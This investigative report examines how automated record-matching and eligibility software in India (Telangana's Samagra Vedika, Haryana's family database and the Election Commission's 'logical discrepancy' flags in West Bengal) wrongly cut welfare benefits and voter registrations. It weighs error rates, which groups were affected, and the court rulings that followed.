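His concern about payments to ineligible people has some support. *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme*, a report by India's national auditor (CAG), compared Telangana's pension list with a state household survey and found that 16% of the households were ineligible according to the survey. But the auditor relied on the same kind of database comparison. It also found no survey data for 19% of the households, so a state that treated a missing record as proof of fraud could wrongly remove many people.

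### The Supreme Court order and the 7.5% figure

S.Q. Masood, a social activist, challenged the cancellations in court. The Telangana High Court declined to hear his petition, so he went to the Supreme Court. The judges heard that the state had applied 17 criteria before cancelling a card. In April 2022, they said the state should have been more cautious and ordered officials to verify all the cancelled cards in the field. Deccan Herald reported 2.1 million cancelled cards, and the Pulitzer Center reported 1.9 million.

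The latest published results go up to July 2022. By then, 491,899 people had applied for verification. The state had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471 (7.5%) of those.

The investigation treats this as evidence that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongly rejected. That holds for the applications the state had processed, but it is not an error rate for all 1.9 million cancelled cards, because the figures leave out roughly three-quarters of the affected families. The overall rate could be lower, because families who knew they were eligible had more reason to apply. It could also be higher, because people who had moved for work, could not read the notice or had given up after earlier refusals were less likely to apply.

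Approvals are also an imperfect test of the original decisions. A family that was too well-off in 2016 might have become poor by 2022, and officials could find new grounds to refuse a family whose card had been wrongly cancelled, as they did with Bee. The 15,471 approvals amount to 0.8% of the cancelled cards. If the state had approved the remaining applications at the same rate, the total would have reached about 37,000, or 1.9%.

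A random sample would have given a much better answer. If officials had visited 2,000 families picked at random from the full list of cancellations and found 7.5% of them eligible, the true share for the whole list would probably have been between 6.3% and 8.7%. They could also have asked each family's caste.

The order did not bring quick relief even to families with strong cases. Maher Bee, whose husband cannot drive because polio paralysed his left leg, applied for a card in 2018. Officials rejected her application in 2021, wrongly saying the family owned a car. In November 2023, the High Court said she was eligible but would have to wait until the state next issued cards.

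### Amnesty's attempted audit

Amnesty spent 2023 trying to test the software independently. It had little hope of getting access to Samagra Vedika itself, so it planned to use EntityMatch, the general-purpose Posidex product that the system is based on. Researchers would submit fabricated welfare records containing a known number of duplicates, then count how many the software found. They also wanted to see whether it wrongly excluded eligible families and whether its errors affected some groups more than others.

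Amnesty never ran its test of Posidex's software because the software cost too much. Buyers may also have to sign a confidentiality agreement, which could stop researchers from publishing what they find. Amnesty sent Posidex a summary of its concerns but had received no reply by publication.

Amnesty acknowledges that even a completed audit would have had limits. The state may use different settings from the standard product, and a test on fabricated records could not have shown how many families in Telangana had lost food.

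The preparation still turned up useful information. The state had refused to release the source code because Posidex held rights over it, but journalists and other researchers had used RTI requests to find out how the data were structured. Their findings were enough for Amnesty to design realistic fake records. The state's presentation to the World Bank listed name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name as the details used for matching. It began with the money the system would save and dealt with false accusations of fraud much later.

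Amnesty concludes that auditors should look for commercial versions of government software, but that governments should provide free access for testing. The second recommendation matters more, because a charity that has to buy each product can test very few, and the supplier can still refuse to sell.

### Haryana's family database

Haryana, a northern state, gives each family an eight-digit number through its Parivar Pehchan Patra, or family identity card. The state launched the card in 2019 and made it compulsory for all welfare schemes a year later. Village data-entry operators collected each family's Aadhaar numbers, bank details and proof of age. A central system then used Aadhaar to find the same people in tax, land, electricity and death records.

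Linking records by Aadhaar number should prevent most mix-ups like the one between Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali. But it cannot correct a record that was already wrong, and it carries the mistake into every scheme that uses the database.

The best-known victim was Dhuli Chand, whose pension stopped in 2022 because the database listed him as dead. His family went to government offices at least ten times. That September, aged 102, he rode through Rohtak in a mock wedding procession, with a band and a sign in the local dialect saying he was alive. Officials then restored his pension, according to Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024). They did not answer his Right to Information request asking what caused the error.

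In other cases the source of the error is clearer. Magzter's *One ID Many Benefits* describes Navin Kumar, who was listed as dead because officials had put his name on his father's death certificate. The Tribune's *Pension predicament digital system fails elderly citizens* reports that a man called Singh lost his pension in October 2025 after his wife died, and that an official blamed an Aadhaar record that nobody had updated in the family database.

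False death records are much older than these databases. In Uttar Pradesh, relatives have long had people declared dead to take their land, and DW reported on an elderly woman whose family suspected that her brother-in-law had bribed officials to declare her dead. A linked database makes false records more damaging because a single entry can stop a pension and a ration at once. It can also make them harder to correct. In July 2022, officials changed the status of Ram Chander and his wife to "Alive" in the family database, but their pensions did not resume immediately because another government database still listed them as dead.

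### How Haryana estimates income

To check the income a family declares, the state consults tax returns, government payrolls, some private wage records and payments to farmers for crops. It also estimates income from electricity use, which could penalise poor families who share a meter. For some families, a local committee assesses the income. Its five members are a government employee, a computer operator, a volunteer, a social worker and a student. Each estimates the family's income separately, and "logic-based artificial intelligence" produces the final figure, according to a written answer by the chief minister in the Haryana Assembly's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023). The state has not published the formula.

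Daya Kor, a 64-year-old widow, lost her pension in March 2022 because the database recorded incomes of ₹600,000 each for her and her nine-year-old granddaughter. Her son, a school bus driver who made about ₹7,000 a month, was the family's only earner. Officials told him to bring an income certificate to correct the entry, but he needed a correct family identity card to get the certificate.

*The Number of discontinued Old-Age Pensions* (Haryana Assembly, 2023) reproduces the state's procedure for old-age pensions, under which such an error takes effect quickly. On the first day of each month, the system checks the recorded income of every pensioner and spouse. If that income exceeds the limit, the welfare department marks the pensioner as inactive and stops the money. The procedure lists a text message for when a pension restarts, but none for when it stops.

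Haryana uses the same procedure to find people about to turn 60 and offer them a pension without an application. Between July 2022 and March 2023, it granted 39,175 pensions this way. This is an advantage over the earlier system for old people who cannot fill in forms.

### How many of Haryana's decisions were wrong

Haryana has published more about its reversals than Telangana has. The table combines the chief minister's answers to the Haryana Assembly in early 2023, including figures for each district, with a figure he gave in August 2023.

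| Benefit | Stopped | Later restored | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions of all kinds, 2022 to 18 February 2023 | 104,655 | 67,614 | 65% |
| The same, without Yamunanagar district | 66,667 | 33,267 | 50% |
| Old-age pensions, as of August 2023 | 63,353 | 44,050 | 70% |
| Ration cards for poor families, December 2022 | 960,235 | 130,068 | 14% |

Yamunanagar, one of Haryana's 22 districts, had more than a third of the stopped pensions, and officials restored 90% of those. This looks like a single large mistake, although the chief minister did not explain it in the answer. In the other 21 districts, the state still reversed half of the decisions to stop pensions.

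These percentages are better evidence of error than Telangana's 7.5% because they cover everyone whose pension stopped, not only people who applied for a review. They are also probably too low, since some eligible people had not yet got their money back. The ration-card figure is harder to interpret because families had to request reissue. ThePrint reported a state statement that about 230,000 cards had been reissued, which would raise the share to 24%.

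Over three years in the same period, Haryana stopped the pensions of 277,115 elderly people and 52,479 widows on the grounds that they were dead. Most of them may well have died, so these figures don't show how many pensions were stopped by mistake.

False reports also came from sources other than the software. Of 22,198 old-age pensions still on hold in March 2023, about 10,600 were on hold because the pensioner had been reported dead and about 9,000 because of income. Most of the death reports seem to have come from young people on a state work scheme, not from the death register.

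The government said it had acted on information that pensioners themselves had supplied. Sofia Dahiya, who headed the department in charge, called the database a "single source of truth" that got services to the right people and prevented leakages. The chief minister pointed to online portals where families could challenge an entry. His successor, Nayab Singh Saini, said the state had only paused payments while it checked discrepancies, according to Outlook India's *Haryana CM Nayab Singh Saini Rejects Congress Claims On Old-Age Pension Cancellation*. Payments to Ram Chander and his wife stopped for about six months.

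Haryana's data also had the opposite fault of listing too many people as poor. Deswal reported that at one point 18.1 million people, nearly 63% of the population, held below-poverty-line cards. Officials doubted the incomes people had declared. The state had good reason to check them, but the high reversal rates suggest that it stopped benefits before the checks were reliable.

### Where the systems stand now

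The family database is still in use. The number of Haryana's ration cards for poor families fell 24%, from 5.25 million in March 2025 to 3.99 million in January 2026, according to assembly data quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Surjewala accuses Haryana BJP govt of cancelling 12L ration cards*. Haryana has only about 2% of India's people, but ETV Bharat's *Govt Tells Parliament 41.41 Lakh Fake Ration Cards Deleted In 2025* (2026) reported that it accounted for 1.34 million of the 4.14 million cards deleted across all states in 2025.

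Aditya Surjewala, an opposition politician, asked whether poverty had really fallen by a quarter in ten months. Saini replied that no card had been removed arbitrarily. He said welfare programmes had raised incomes, many families had withdrawn voluntarily and the state had rechecked incomes (Rediff's *Haryana CM Saini Denies Opposition's Pension Cancellation Claims* (2026)). Rising incomes are unlikely to explain such a sudden fall, but the earlier total was implausibly high, so many of the families removed may not have been poor.

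The government's later actions suggest it also had doubts. In May 2026, Saini told officials to complete income checks through village assemblies, where neighbours can object to a wrong figure (Punjab Kesari's *Complete income verification through Gram Sabhas, says Haryana CM* (2026)). In July, the state announced home visits to recheck about 400,000 cancelled cards, according to Punjab Kesari's *हरियाणा सरकार की बड़ी राहत* (2026). Punjab Kesari reported that the state still cancelled another 13,265 cards in September, for reasons including higher recorded incomes and large electricity bills.

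Samagra Vedika's current role is less clear. A new Telangana government took office in December 2023, and the next month it was using the same technology to assess new ration cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). In 2025, it based eligibility on a household survey and invited objections at local meetings (Siasat's *Telangana govt to begin ration card distribution from March 1*). Officials also visited applicants to check for vehicles and look at electricity bills, Siasat's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* reported. Such a visit would have shown that Bismillah Bee had no car. By July 2026, the state had 10.5 million cards covering 34 million people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026), up from about 9 million cards before the new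 round. It is unknown whether the software still screens applications before or after the visits.

Other states, including Karnataka, Tamil Nadu, and Jammu and Kashmir, have built similar databases. Rajasthan plans to use machine learning to build "360-degree profiles" of its residents. More than a million of its nine million pensioners had already lost payments under Aadhaar-based checks, and officials said automated processes had made 95% of the decisions to declare someone dead (Pulitzer Center's *In One Indian State, Tech Companies Gain, Elders Lose* (2025)). Sangri Devi, a visually impaired villager, was among those declared dead. Her family did not learn why her ₹750 pension had stopped until Decode investigated.

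Failures in one system can affect decisions in another. In July 2026, Delhi cancelled 179,825 ration cards, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi govt cancels 1.79 lakh ration cards for violating eligibility criteria* (2026). About 144,000 belonged to households in which, according to the tax authority, someone earned over ₹600,000 a year. The tax record is fairly strong evidence that a household is ineligible, if it belongs to the right person. Delhi cancelled over 35,000 other cards because nobody had collected grain for a year. Some of those families may not have needed it, but the records would look the same for a widow who couldn't collect grain because her fingerprints never worked. The Reporters' Collective reported that officials in West Bengal are using deletions from the voter rolls to remove people from the food programme.

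### Who is likelier to be mismatched

People with common names face the greatest risk of a false match. Two records that share a rare name probably belong to the same person, but a shared "Syed Ali" or "Ram Kumar" is weak evidence. Good software gives less weight to common names, but it is not known whether Samagra Vedika does. Both Bismillah Bee and Maher Bee are Muslim, but two cases from a city with a large Muslim population are too few to show that Muslims lost cards at a higher rate.

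When a name is spelled differently across records, the software may fail to link a car to its owner, or fail to find an eligible family in a survey or register where the family must appear to qualify. Clerks often have to choose how to write a Telugu or Urdu name in English letters, so two offices may spell it differently even if the family never has. Many people also have no fixed surname, and some records give only one name, which leaves the software with less to compare.

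Matching causes particular problems for widows. Telangana's system uses the father's name, but Indian forms often record a married woman under her husband's name, so her records may not match. A widow's eligibility may also depend on her late husband's records, as Bismillah Bee's did. Pulitzer Center reporting found that the Telangana system had overstated the incomes of poor widows. The state issues each ration card in the name of the family's oldest woman, so she is often the one who has to contest its cancellation.

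Some checks in Haryana target groups that are likely to include many widows. In June 2026, the state began verifying 354,000 people listed as living alone, according to Punjab Kesari's *हरियाणा में इन लोगों पर सरकार की नजर* (2026). The same month, it gave old-age, widow and disability pensioners 30 days to verify their date of birth or lose their payments, Punjab Kesari reported. People who never went to school and were born at home often have no proof of age. In July, the state relaxed the rule to accept a son's or daughter's documents, according to Punjab Kesari, but this does not help pensioners without children.

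Disabled people can lose their pensions when state records wrongly list them as dead or able-bodied. Krishan, a 54-year-old from Sonepat district, had received a disability pension since 1980. The state then listed him as dead (The Tribune's *Errors in death related records several persons denied pension for months*). The Reporters' Collective's *Algorithm's Snatch Welfare from Poor* found that state systems also recorded disabled people as able-bodied.

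The official figures do not show whether widows or disabled people fared worse than other pensioners. In February 2023, Haryana was still withholding 28,725 old-age, 5,862 widow and 1,087 disability pensions. The state did not say how many of each type of pension it had originally stopped, so the share it restored cannot be compared across the three groups.

There appears to be no published breakdown by caste for either Telangana or Haryana. Surjewala listed SC, ST and backward-class families among those who had lost ration cards in Haryana. These groups are poorer on average, so they probably did lose many. It is unknown whether they lost them more often than equally poor families of other castes.

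## Software that flags voters by name and family

In December 2025, the Election Commission of India began using software that linked voters to their parents and grandparents and flagged those whose family records looked implausible. The software was part of the Special Intensive Revision (SIR), a re-registration of voters that began in Bihar in June 2025 and has since reached most of the country. The effects are best documented in West Bengal, an eastern state bordering Bangladesh, which had 76.6 million registered voters and an election due in April 2026.

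### How the software works

Each voter had to fill in a form and link themselves to the roll from the last such revision (2002 in West Bengal). People on the old roll could point to their own entry, and younger voters could name a parent or grandparent. Anyone who could do neither was "unmapped" and had to produce documents. According to The Reporters' Collective, the Commission's head, Gyanesh Kumar, said this linking, or mapping, would move the burden of proof from citizens to the database.

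The 2002 rolls were on paper, so the Commission had them converted into searchable text. Local election staff typed in the details from the new forms. The software then compared the forms with the rolls and flagged links that broke certain rules. The Commission called these links "logical discrepancies". Fathima and Singaravel, in *Explained*, note that this term does not appear in election law and that the rules vary between states, with up to 11 in Karnataka.

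A mistake in either the old roll or the new form can produce a flag. A senior state election official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody had tested the conversion of the old rolls and that he did not know whether it was 95% or 60% accurate. People suffer here when the software fails to match two records of the same family, whereas the main danger in Telangana's entity resolution was a false match.

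The Commission had recently stopped using similar software to find duplicate voters in Bihar, telling the Supreme Court that its accuracy was "variable" and that many suspected duplicates were not duplicates. Within months, the new software had flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, 41% of that state's electorate. Officials had no written instructions on what evidence would clear a flag.

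### What each rule catches

West Bengal's chief electoral officer announced the first totals in mid-December, as NDTV's *7.6% Voters Removed From West Bengal Draft Roll, 1.6 Crore Under Scanner* (2025) reported. Millennium Post published lower figures in early January.

| Rule the voter's record broke | Mid-December 2025 | Early January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Father's name differs from the 2002 roll | 8.50 million | 5.1 million |
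| Too many voters linked to one person | 2.42 million | 2.3 million |
| Over 45 but not linked to their own 2002 entry | 2.07 million | not listed |
| Gender does not match | 1.35 million | not listed |
| Less than 15 years younger than a parent | 1.20 million | 0.47 million |
| More than 50 years younger than a parent | 0.88 million | 0.84 million |
| Less than 40 years younger than a grandparent | 0.33 million | 0.3 million |

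The name rule produced the most flags. The Wire, a news site, found them concentrated in the Muslim-majority districts of the centre and north, and in the northern hills, where many Gorkhas (a Nepali-speaking people) and Adivasis live. Many Muslims in the state have no fixed surname. "Mohammed" may appear as "Md." or not at all, and "Hossain" may be spelled "Hussain". In the hills, "Tshering" may appear as "Shering", and a family may use the clan names Subba and Limbu interchangeably.

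High-caste Hindus can have the same problem. Kalyan Banerjee, a member of parliament, told the Supreme Court that his son came under scrutiny because "Banerjee" is the English form of "Bandopadhyay", according to Krishnan's *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?* A list of known equivalents would fix most such cases, but a title that appears in only some of a person's records is harder for software to handle.

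The 15-year rule can catch the children of very young mothers. The Wire points to early marriage in Adivasi areas and cites survey data showing that nearly 2% of 15-year-old girls had begun childbearing. Early births probably explain only a minority of the flags, because the rule requires a birth at 14 or younger. The count also fell by 60% before officials began hearing these cases, which suggests that many of the recorded ages were wrong. The software flagged Amartya Sen, the Nobel laureate in economics, apparently because it misread the Bengali digit for 4, which looks like an 8, and calculated that his mother was less than 15 years older than him.

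The limit on descendants was meant to catch people who falsely claim a stranger as a parent. CDJ Law Journal's *West Bengal SIR shows ‘logical discrepancies’ that defy scientific possibilities* (2026) describes an affidavit in which the Commission said two people had more than 200 "children" each. Such cases need checking, but they are rare. According to the affidavit, 206,056 people had more than six voters linked to them. Using the Commission's data, The Wire reports that only 8,682 had more than ten. About 96% of the people over the limit had between seven and ten, which is possible for parents who raised their families decades ago. The software flags all the children, so one large family can receive seven or more notices.

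The Commission defended the limit by noting that the average Indian household had 4.4 members in 2019–21, which it took to mean two or three children. That average is weak evidence of how many grown children a person on a 2002 roll might have. The Commission also justified the 50-year rule by saying that women rarely have children after 45, but this does not apply to fathers.

Marriage makes several of the rules harder for women to satisfy, though none of them mentions it. A bride usually moves to her husband's home, so her parents' 2002 entry may be in another constituency or state. Her own voter record often names her husband instead of her father, and she may have changed her surname or title. BehanBox's *Over 61 Lakh Women Dropped from Bengal Voter Rolls* reports that name changes after marriage led to scrutiny even for women with passports. Women are also less likely to have the school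 certificates or government employment papers that could resolve a flag.

### Why the published totals differ

The mid-December total of 16.7 million equals the sum of the counts for the seven rules, so a voter flagged under two rules may be counted twice. An internal list from the same month gave 13.1 million, and Millennium Post reported 13.6 million after the draft roll was published. By early January, the figure had dropped to 9.4 million. Free Press Journal's *Election Commission Of India Gives Breakup Of 91.46 Lakh 'Logical Discrepancy' Cases* gave 9.1 million. That was 24% of the 38.3 million voters who had linked themselves through a relative, according to Lokmat Times' *SIR in Bengal* (2026).

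Part of the fall came from the two rules missing from the January breakdown. Corrections and changes to the software probably account for much of the rest. The Commission repeatedly adjusted the software in at least one state during the revision.

But on 19 January, the Supreme Court of India's order in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026) again put the number of discrepancy cases at about 13.6 million. The court may have been given the December figure, or the Commission may have sent notices to people it had stopped counting. The second explanation is plausible because, according to the order, 14 million people had received notices. Later counts of voters "under adjudication" are lower because they cover only cases still unresolved after the hearings.

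### From a flag to a deletion

A flagged voter received a notice to attend a hearing with documents. By law, the local registration officer decides whether someone stays on the roll. But The Reporters' Collective found that in West Bengal, a change to the Commission's software made these officers wait for approval from more senior officials. The Commission also sent central government employees to monitor the hearings, which it did not do in other states.

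The volume of summonses left little time to examine individual cases. One officer in Kolkata, the state capital, described signing 4,000 a day. By 24 January, officials had prepared over 15 million summonses and delivered 9.5 million, but only 3 million voters had attended hearings, according to internal data seen by The Reporters' Collective.

In January, the Supreme Court ordered officials to display the names of flagged voters in public places, accept documents from a representative and give receipts. It also gave voters ten more days to respond. The court later appointed judicial officers to decide the unresolved cases. About 6 million people were still under adjudication when the Commission published its final roll on 28 February.

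In April, the judicial officers' decisions brought the total number of removals to 9,083,345, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *SIR effect! 26 lakh additional voters removed from list in West Bengal* (2026). The electorate had shrunk to 67.7 million. The removals came in three stages:

- About 5.8 million people were left off the draft roll in December, mostly because local officials had listed them as dead, moved or absent.
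- Another 546,053 were deleted by 28 February.
- About 2.7 million were removed after adjudication.

The discrepancy software therefore accounted for roughly 30% of the 9.1 million removals, so critics who attribute all of them to it overstate its effect. *Prasenjit Bose versus Election Commission of India* (Bose, 2026), a petition by an official of the opposition Congress party, points out that only 99,118 formal requests for deletion were on record by 20 January, less than a fifth of the number deleted in the second stage.

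The 2.7 million removed after adjudication were about 45% of the people in that category, but only a fifth of the 13.6 million discrepancy cases. Even if all those removals were correct, about four in five flags were false alarms.

Some of the removals were wrong. Mohtab Sheikh, a Congress candidate, could not file his nomination because he was under adjudication. A tribunal later found an inconsistency in his father's details but no valid reason to exclude him. Alt News, a fact-checking site, reported that Mohammed Shamim Akhtar, who had served in the air force for 17 years and been on the electoral roll since 2002, was removed without a hearing or an explanation.

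### Appeals and restorations

People removed after adjudication can appeal to special tribunals. The best available figures on the results come from the state election office's reply to a right-to-information request, which Chatterjee reported in *West Bengal SIR*. By 7 August 2026, the tribunals had decided 82,782 appeals. They put or kept 75,443 people (91%) on the roll and excluded 7,339.

The 91% rate may not hold for all 2.7 million removals, because the tribunals had decided only about 2% of the appeals and the first cases were not a random sample. Election candidates got early hearings, and people with lawyers or strong documents probably did too. The decisions do show that tens of thousands of eligible people could not vote in April. As with Telangana's cancelled ration cards, estimating the overall error rate would take a random sample.

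By September, the tribunals had disposed of 102,231 of the 3,820,683 appeals filed, according to The New Indian Express' *Bengal SIR* (2026). At that pace, the remaining appeals would take more than 15 years. Roy's *West Bengal SIR* reported that the Supreme Court has said they should all be decided before the 2029 national election.

Some appeals oppose a voter's inclusion. In August, a lawyer told the court that these made up 80% of appeals (Jain (2026), *80% Appeals In Tribunals Challenge Voter Inclusion*). The Commission later said that 1.6 million appeals, about 42%, opposed inclusions and 2.2 million came from excluded voters. It also proposed more tribunals (Jain (2026), *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters*).

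Deleted voters also complained to the Supreme Court that they had lost their subsidised rations, and the judges sent them to the Calcutta High Court.

### Muslim voters

The Wire found a correlation of 0.80 across West Bengal's districts between the Muslim share of the population and the share of voters flagged for having too many relatives linked to one person. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two shares rise together perfectly.) The state has only 24 election districts, and district averages cannot show whether the flagged people were Muslim.

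Alt News produced much stronger evidence by digitising 1,281,764 voter records from six constituencies. The rolls do not record religion, so it classified each voter by religion and gave each classification a confidence score. It found that 42.2% of Muslims were under adjudication, about 12 times the 3.5% rate among Hindus. It published separate rates for four of the constituencies.

| Constituency | Muslim share of voters | Muslims under adjudication | Hindus under adjudication |
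|---|---|---|---|
| Samserganj | 82.0% | 55.1% | 2.3% |
| Mothabari | 69.5% | 54.2% | 3.0% |
| Manikchak | 49.4% | 50.6% | 1.2% |
| Baharampur | 26.9% | 10.8% | 2.4% |

In the two Kolkata constituencies, Bhabanipur and Ballygunge, Muslims were 3.1 times as likely as Hindus to be under adjudication.

Errors in classifying religion could not plausibly create gaps this large, and neither could differences in income between neighbours, especially in Manikchak, where the ratio was 42. But the constituencies Alt News chose were not typical. Nearly 24% of their voters were under adjudication, compared with 8.5% across the state, so the 42.2% rate does not apply to all Muslims in West Bengal.

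The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the officials who handled its flags. Muslims in Manikchak were almost five times as likely to be under adjudication as Muslims in Baharampur. Muslim names are unlikely to vary that much more in spelling in Manikchak, and the same rules applied in both places. The old rolls may have differed in quality, or officials may have cleared flags more readily in Baharampur. Alt News notes that Baharampur was the only one of the six constituencies that the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs nationally, won in 2021, but six constituencies are too few to test whether that mattered.

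A separate analysis by The Wire of constituencies across the state found that those with more Muslims had more voters under adjudication and more removals through that route. But the highest rates of removal from the December draft were elsewhere, in Kolkata and nearby industrial areas. This also suggests that the disparity arose mainly in the discrepancy process.

### Caste and tribe

The evidence on caste is weaker. The Wire found a correlation of 0.64 between districts' Scheduled Tribe (ST) population and flags for parents less than 15 years older than their children. Its explanation is early motherhood, but less accurate ages in the old rolls of remote districts could also produce the correlation. Distinguishing between the two would require checking birth dates for a sample of flagged families.

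Constituencies with a higher Scheduled Caste (SC) population tended to lose a smaller share of their voters, according to The Wire. But the Matuas, a mostly SC community with roots in what is now Bangladesh, fared worse. Many arrived long after the partition of 1947, and some have no relative on the 2002 roll. Nearly one voter in ten was unmapped in constituencies where Matuas are numerous, compared with about 2% in the Muslim-majority districts of Murshidabad and Malda. Krishnaganj and Bagda, two border constituencies with many SC refugees, also had high rejection rates at adjudication.

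Being unmapped is a different problem from being flagged. A Muslim family in Malda may have found its entry on the 2002 voter roll and then received a notice because of a spelling mismatch, while a Matua family may have had no entry to find. A better name-matching program could help only the first family. In Malda and Murshidabad, river erosion has also left some families with documents that refer to villages that no longer exist.

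No study of West Bengal appears to have matched individual removals to voters' caste. Names would be a poor substitute for caste records because they indicate religion much more reliably than caste. The published counts don't cover disability either.

### The claim that most removed voters were women

The counts in a BehanBox article do not support its widely repeated claim that 61.8% of the 9.08 million people removed in West Bengal were women. BehanBox, a news site on gender, based the claim on data from the Sabar Institute, a research non-profit in Kolkata. The table's figures come from the article, except for the number of women under adjudication, which is the total minus the first two stages.

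| Stage | People | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left off the December draft roll | 5.82 million | 3,120,834 | 53.6% |
| Deleted by 28 February | 546,053 | 277,877 | 50.9% |
| Under adjudication on 28 February | 6,006,675 | 2,794,675 | 46.5% |
| Total | 12.37 million | 6,193,386 | 50.1% |

BehanBox reports the December share as both 53.8% and 53.6%, apparently because of rounding. Its state average of 50.06% for all stages combined matches the table.

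The article's total of 6.19 million women includes all those under adjudication, but more than half of the people under adjudication later kept their vote. For women to make up 61.8% of the final 9.08 million removals, they would have to be about 82% of the people removed after adjudication, even though they were less than half of those sent to adjudication. If adjudicators removed men and women at the same rate, women would be about 51% of all removals. The Commission had not published the actual figure when the article appeared.

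Based on figures in Eastern Mirror, women were 48.9% of the electorate in February and about 49% before the revision. They were therefore about 1.2 times as likely as men to be left off the December draft. Among people still on the roll in February, women were about 0.9 times as likely as men to be under adjudication.

The gender gap appeared in the house-to-house stage rather than in the software's flags. The main official reason for removing women was that they had "permanently shifted", probably in many cases because of marriage. Deleting a bride's entry at her parents' address is correct if she is registered at her new home, but if she isn't, she loses her vote. The published figures don't show how many women were in each position. Of the 964,837 applications to join the roll received by 20 January, including those from first-time voters, only 182,036 had led to an addition by the end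 of February.

The gender gap was wider in constituencies reserved for SC and ST candidates. Women made up 57.6% of December removals in the SC seats and 57.9% in the ST seats. Across all stages, including adjudication, the shares were 52.4% and 53.4%. BehanBox concludes that most of the women removed in one heavily Adivasi region were Adivasi. This may be true, but people of every caste vote in reserved constituencies, and the figures give only women's share of removals, so they do not show what proportion of Dalit or Adivasi women lost their vote.

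### Lists without a gender column

The Commission has since made this kind of check harder. The Reporters' Collective examined lists of flagged voters from six of the 19 states and territories in the revision's third phase and found that none included the voter's gender, which the earlier lists had. The Commission did not respond to questions about the change.

The Sabar Institute partly worked around this in five constituencies in Jharkhand. It digitised the lists of unmapped voters and counted titles that only women use there, such as Devi, Bibi, Khatun and Bewa. People with these titles made up 47.8% of the list in Rajmahal, 45.3% in Pakur and 25% in Dumka. The true share of women must be higher, because some women have names that men also use.

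The institute also counted surnames among unmapped voters. In Shikaripara, an ST-reserved constituency, more than 37% of them had one of five Adivasi surnames, including Murmu and Soren. In Barhait, also reserved for ST candidates, a quarter had one of four such surnames.

These counts of who was on the lists do not establish a disparity because they lack a baseline. If 48% of all voters in Rajmahal have women's titles, an even-handed process would produce the same share among unmapped voters. Murmu and Soren are also common names throughout this part of Jharkhand. The institute could settle the question by comparing the rates of these titles and surnames on the lists with their rates on each constituency's full roll.

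### The Commission's defence and the Supreme Court

In its January affidavit, the Commission said that a discrepancy "merely leads to issuance of notice" and that a voter could resolve it with an explanation or documents. It said there had been no "centralised software-based deletions" and denied that the flags fell mainly on women and minorities. *Can't Interfere with Poll Results* (Roy, 2026) reports that the Commission later argued that judicial officers had rejected 47% of the cases they heard.

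The first point is formally correct, since a person made the final decision on each flagged voter. But with millions of cases and little time, the flag determined who had to prove their eligibility, and some people were deleted without a hearing. The 47% rejection rate shows that many voters failed to satisfy a judicial officer, but they may still have been eligible, and the tribunals have reversed many of the decisions they have reviewed. The Wire also found large differences in rejection rates between constituencies, which suggests that officers applied different standards. The adjudication figures are consistent with the Commission's denial about women, but the Alt News records contradict its denial about Muslims, at least in the six constituencies.

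Deshpande defends the revision in *Why a former SC judge and a sitting one are wrong*, arguing that very few people appealed outside West Bengal and that the revision was barely an issue in other state elections. The lack of appeals is weak evidence, because many wrongly removed people never complain. What officials did with the flags mattered more than how many there were. Madhya Pradesh had a much higher share of flagged voters in December than West Bengal, yet only West Bengal put millions of people under adjudication.

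The Supreme Court upheld the Bihar revision on 27 May 2026. The judges found it lawful and proportionate, and said the Commission could make a limited inquiry into citizenship for electoral purposes. If the Commission concludes that someone is not a citizen, it must refer the case to the central government. In the judgment, which Bose's petition quotes at length, the judges acknowledged that the original process had raised legitimate concerns, and that migrants, rural people and the poor could find it hardest to contest an exclusion. They said the court's own interventions had dealt with these concerns, for instance by making the Commission accept Aadhaar as proof of identity and publish the names of about 6.5 million excluded people, with the reasons for their exclusion.

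That judgment did not cover the discrepancy software, which the Commission had not used in Bihar. On 28 October, the Commission's lawyer argued that the court had examined every step of the revision. Justice Joymalya Bagchi replied that the court had allowed the "logical discrepancy" category in West Bengal only as an interim arrangement. "We have not finally adjudicated upon the legality" of the exercise, he said (Roy, *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR*). The judges also asked how someone already on the 2003 roll could be a logical discrepancy (Jain, 2026, *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement*).

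A ruling against the category might come too late for the people who couldn't vote in April because of it. The court refused to halt the revision, and said on 13 April, shortly before polling, that it would not interfere with a result unless the winning margin was smaller than the number of people excluded. The software remains in use in other states. In September, the judges questioned what they called mechanical notices to voters in Delhi (Roy, in *Delhi SIR*). They are due to hear further petitions against the revision on 9 December 2026, according to the Tamil newspaper Dinamani.

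## Facial recognition and crime databases in policing

Unlike the flagged voters in West Bengal, who received a notice, people on a police watch list may never learn they are on it, because Indian courts treat such lists as internal documents. Police across India are now making these lists searchable by name and face, and some entries reflect a colonial idea that whole communities are criminal.

### From criminal tribes to habitual offenders

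The Criminal Tribes Act of 1871 allowed the colonial government to declare an entire community "addicted" to crime. The government registered members, who could not leave a set area without a pass, and village watchmen could arrest them without a warrant. The act also created a register of "eunuchs", a colonial term that included Hijras, and punished those who appeared in public dressed as women. A 1911 law let officials take registered people's fingerprints. The Supreme Court described this history in a 2024 judgment, reproduced by Supreme Court Cases, that put the number of listed tribes and castes at around 150.

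In 1951, a government committee found that, apart from a few hardened criminals, people in the communities listed under the Criminal Tribes Act were no different from others of the same economic and social status. It recommended a law on habitual offenders that ignored caste and birth. The government repealed the act the next year, and the communities became known as denotified tribes. Several states passed habitual-offender laws, and 14 states and territories still have one, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *India's Habitual Offender Laws*. Supreme Court Observer's *Discrimination in Prisons* notes that these laws define an offender without mentioning caste.

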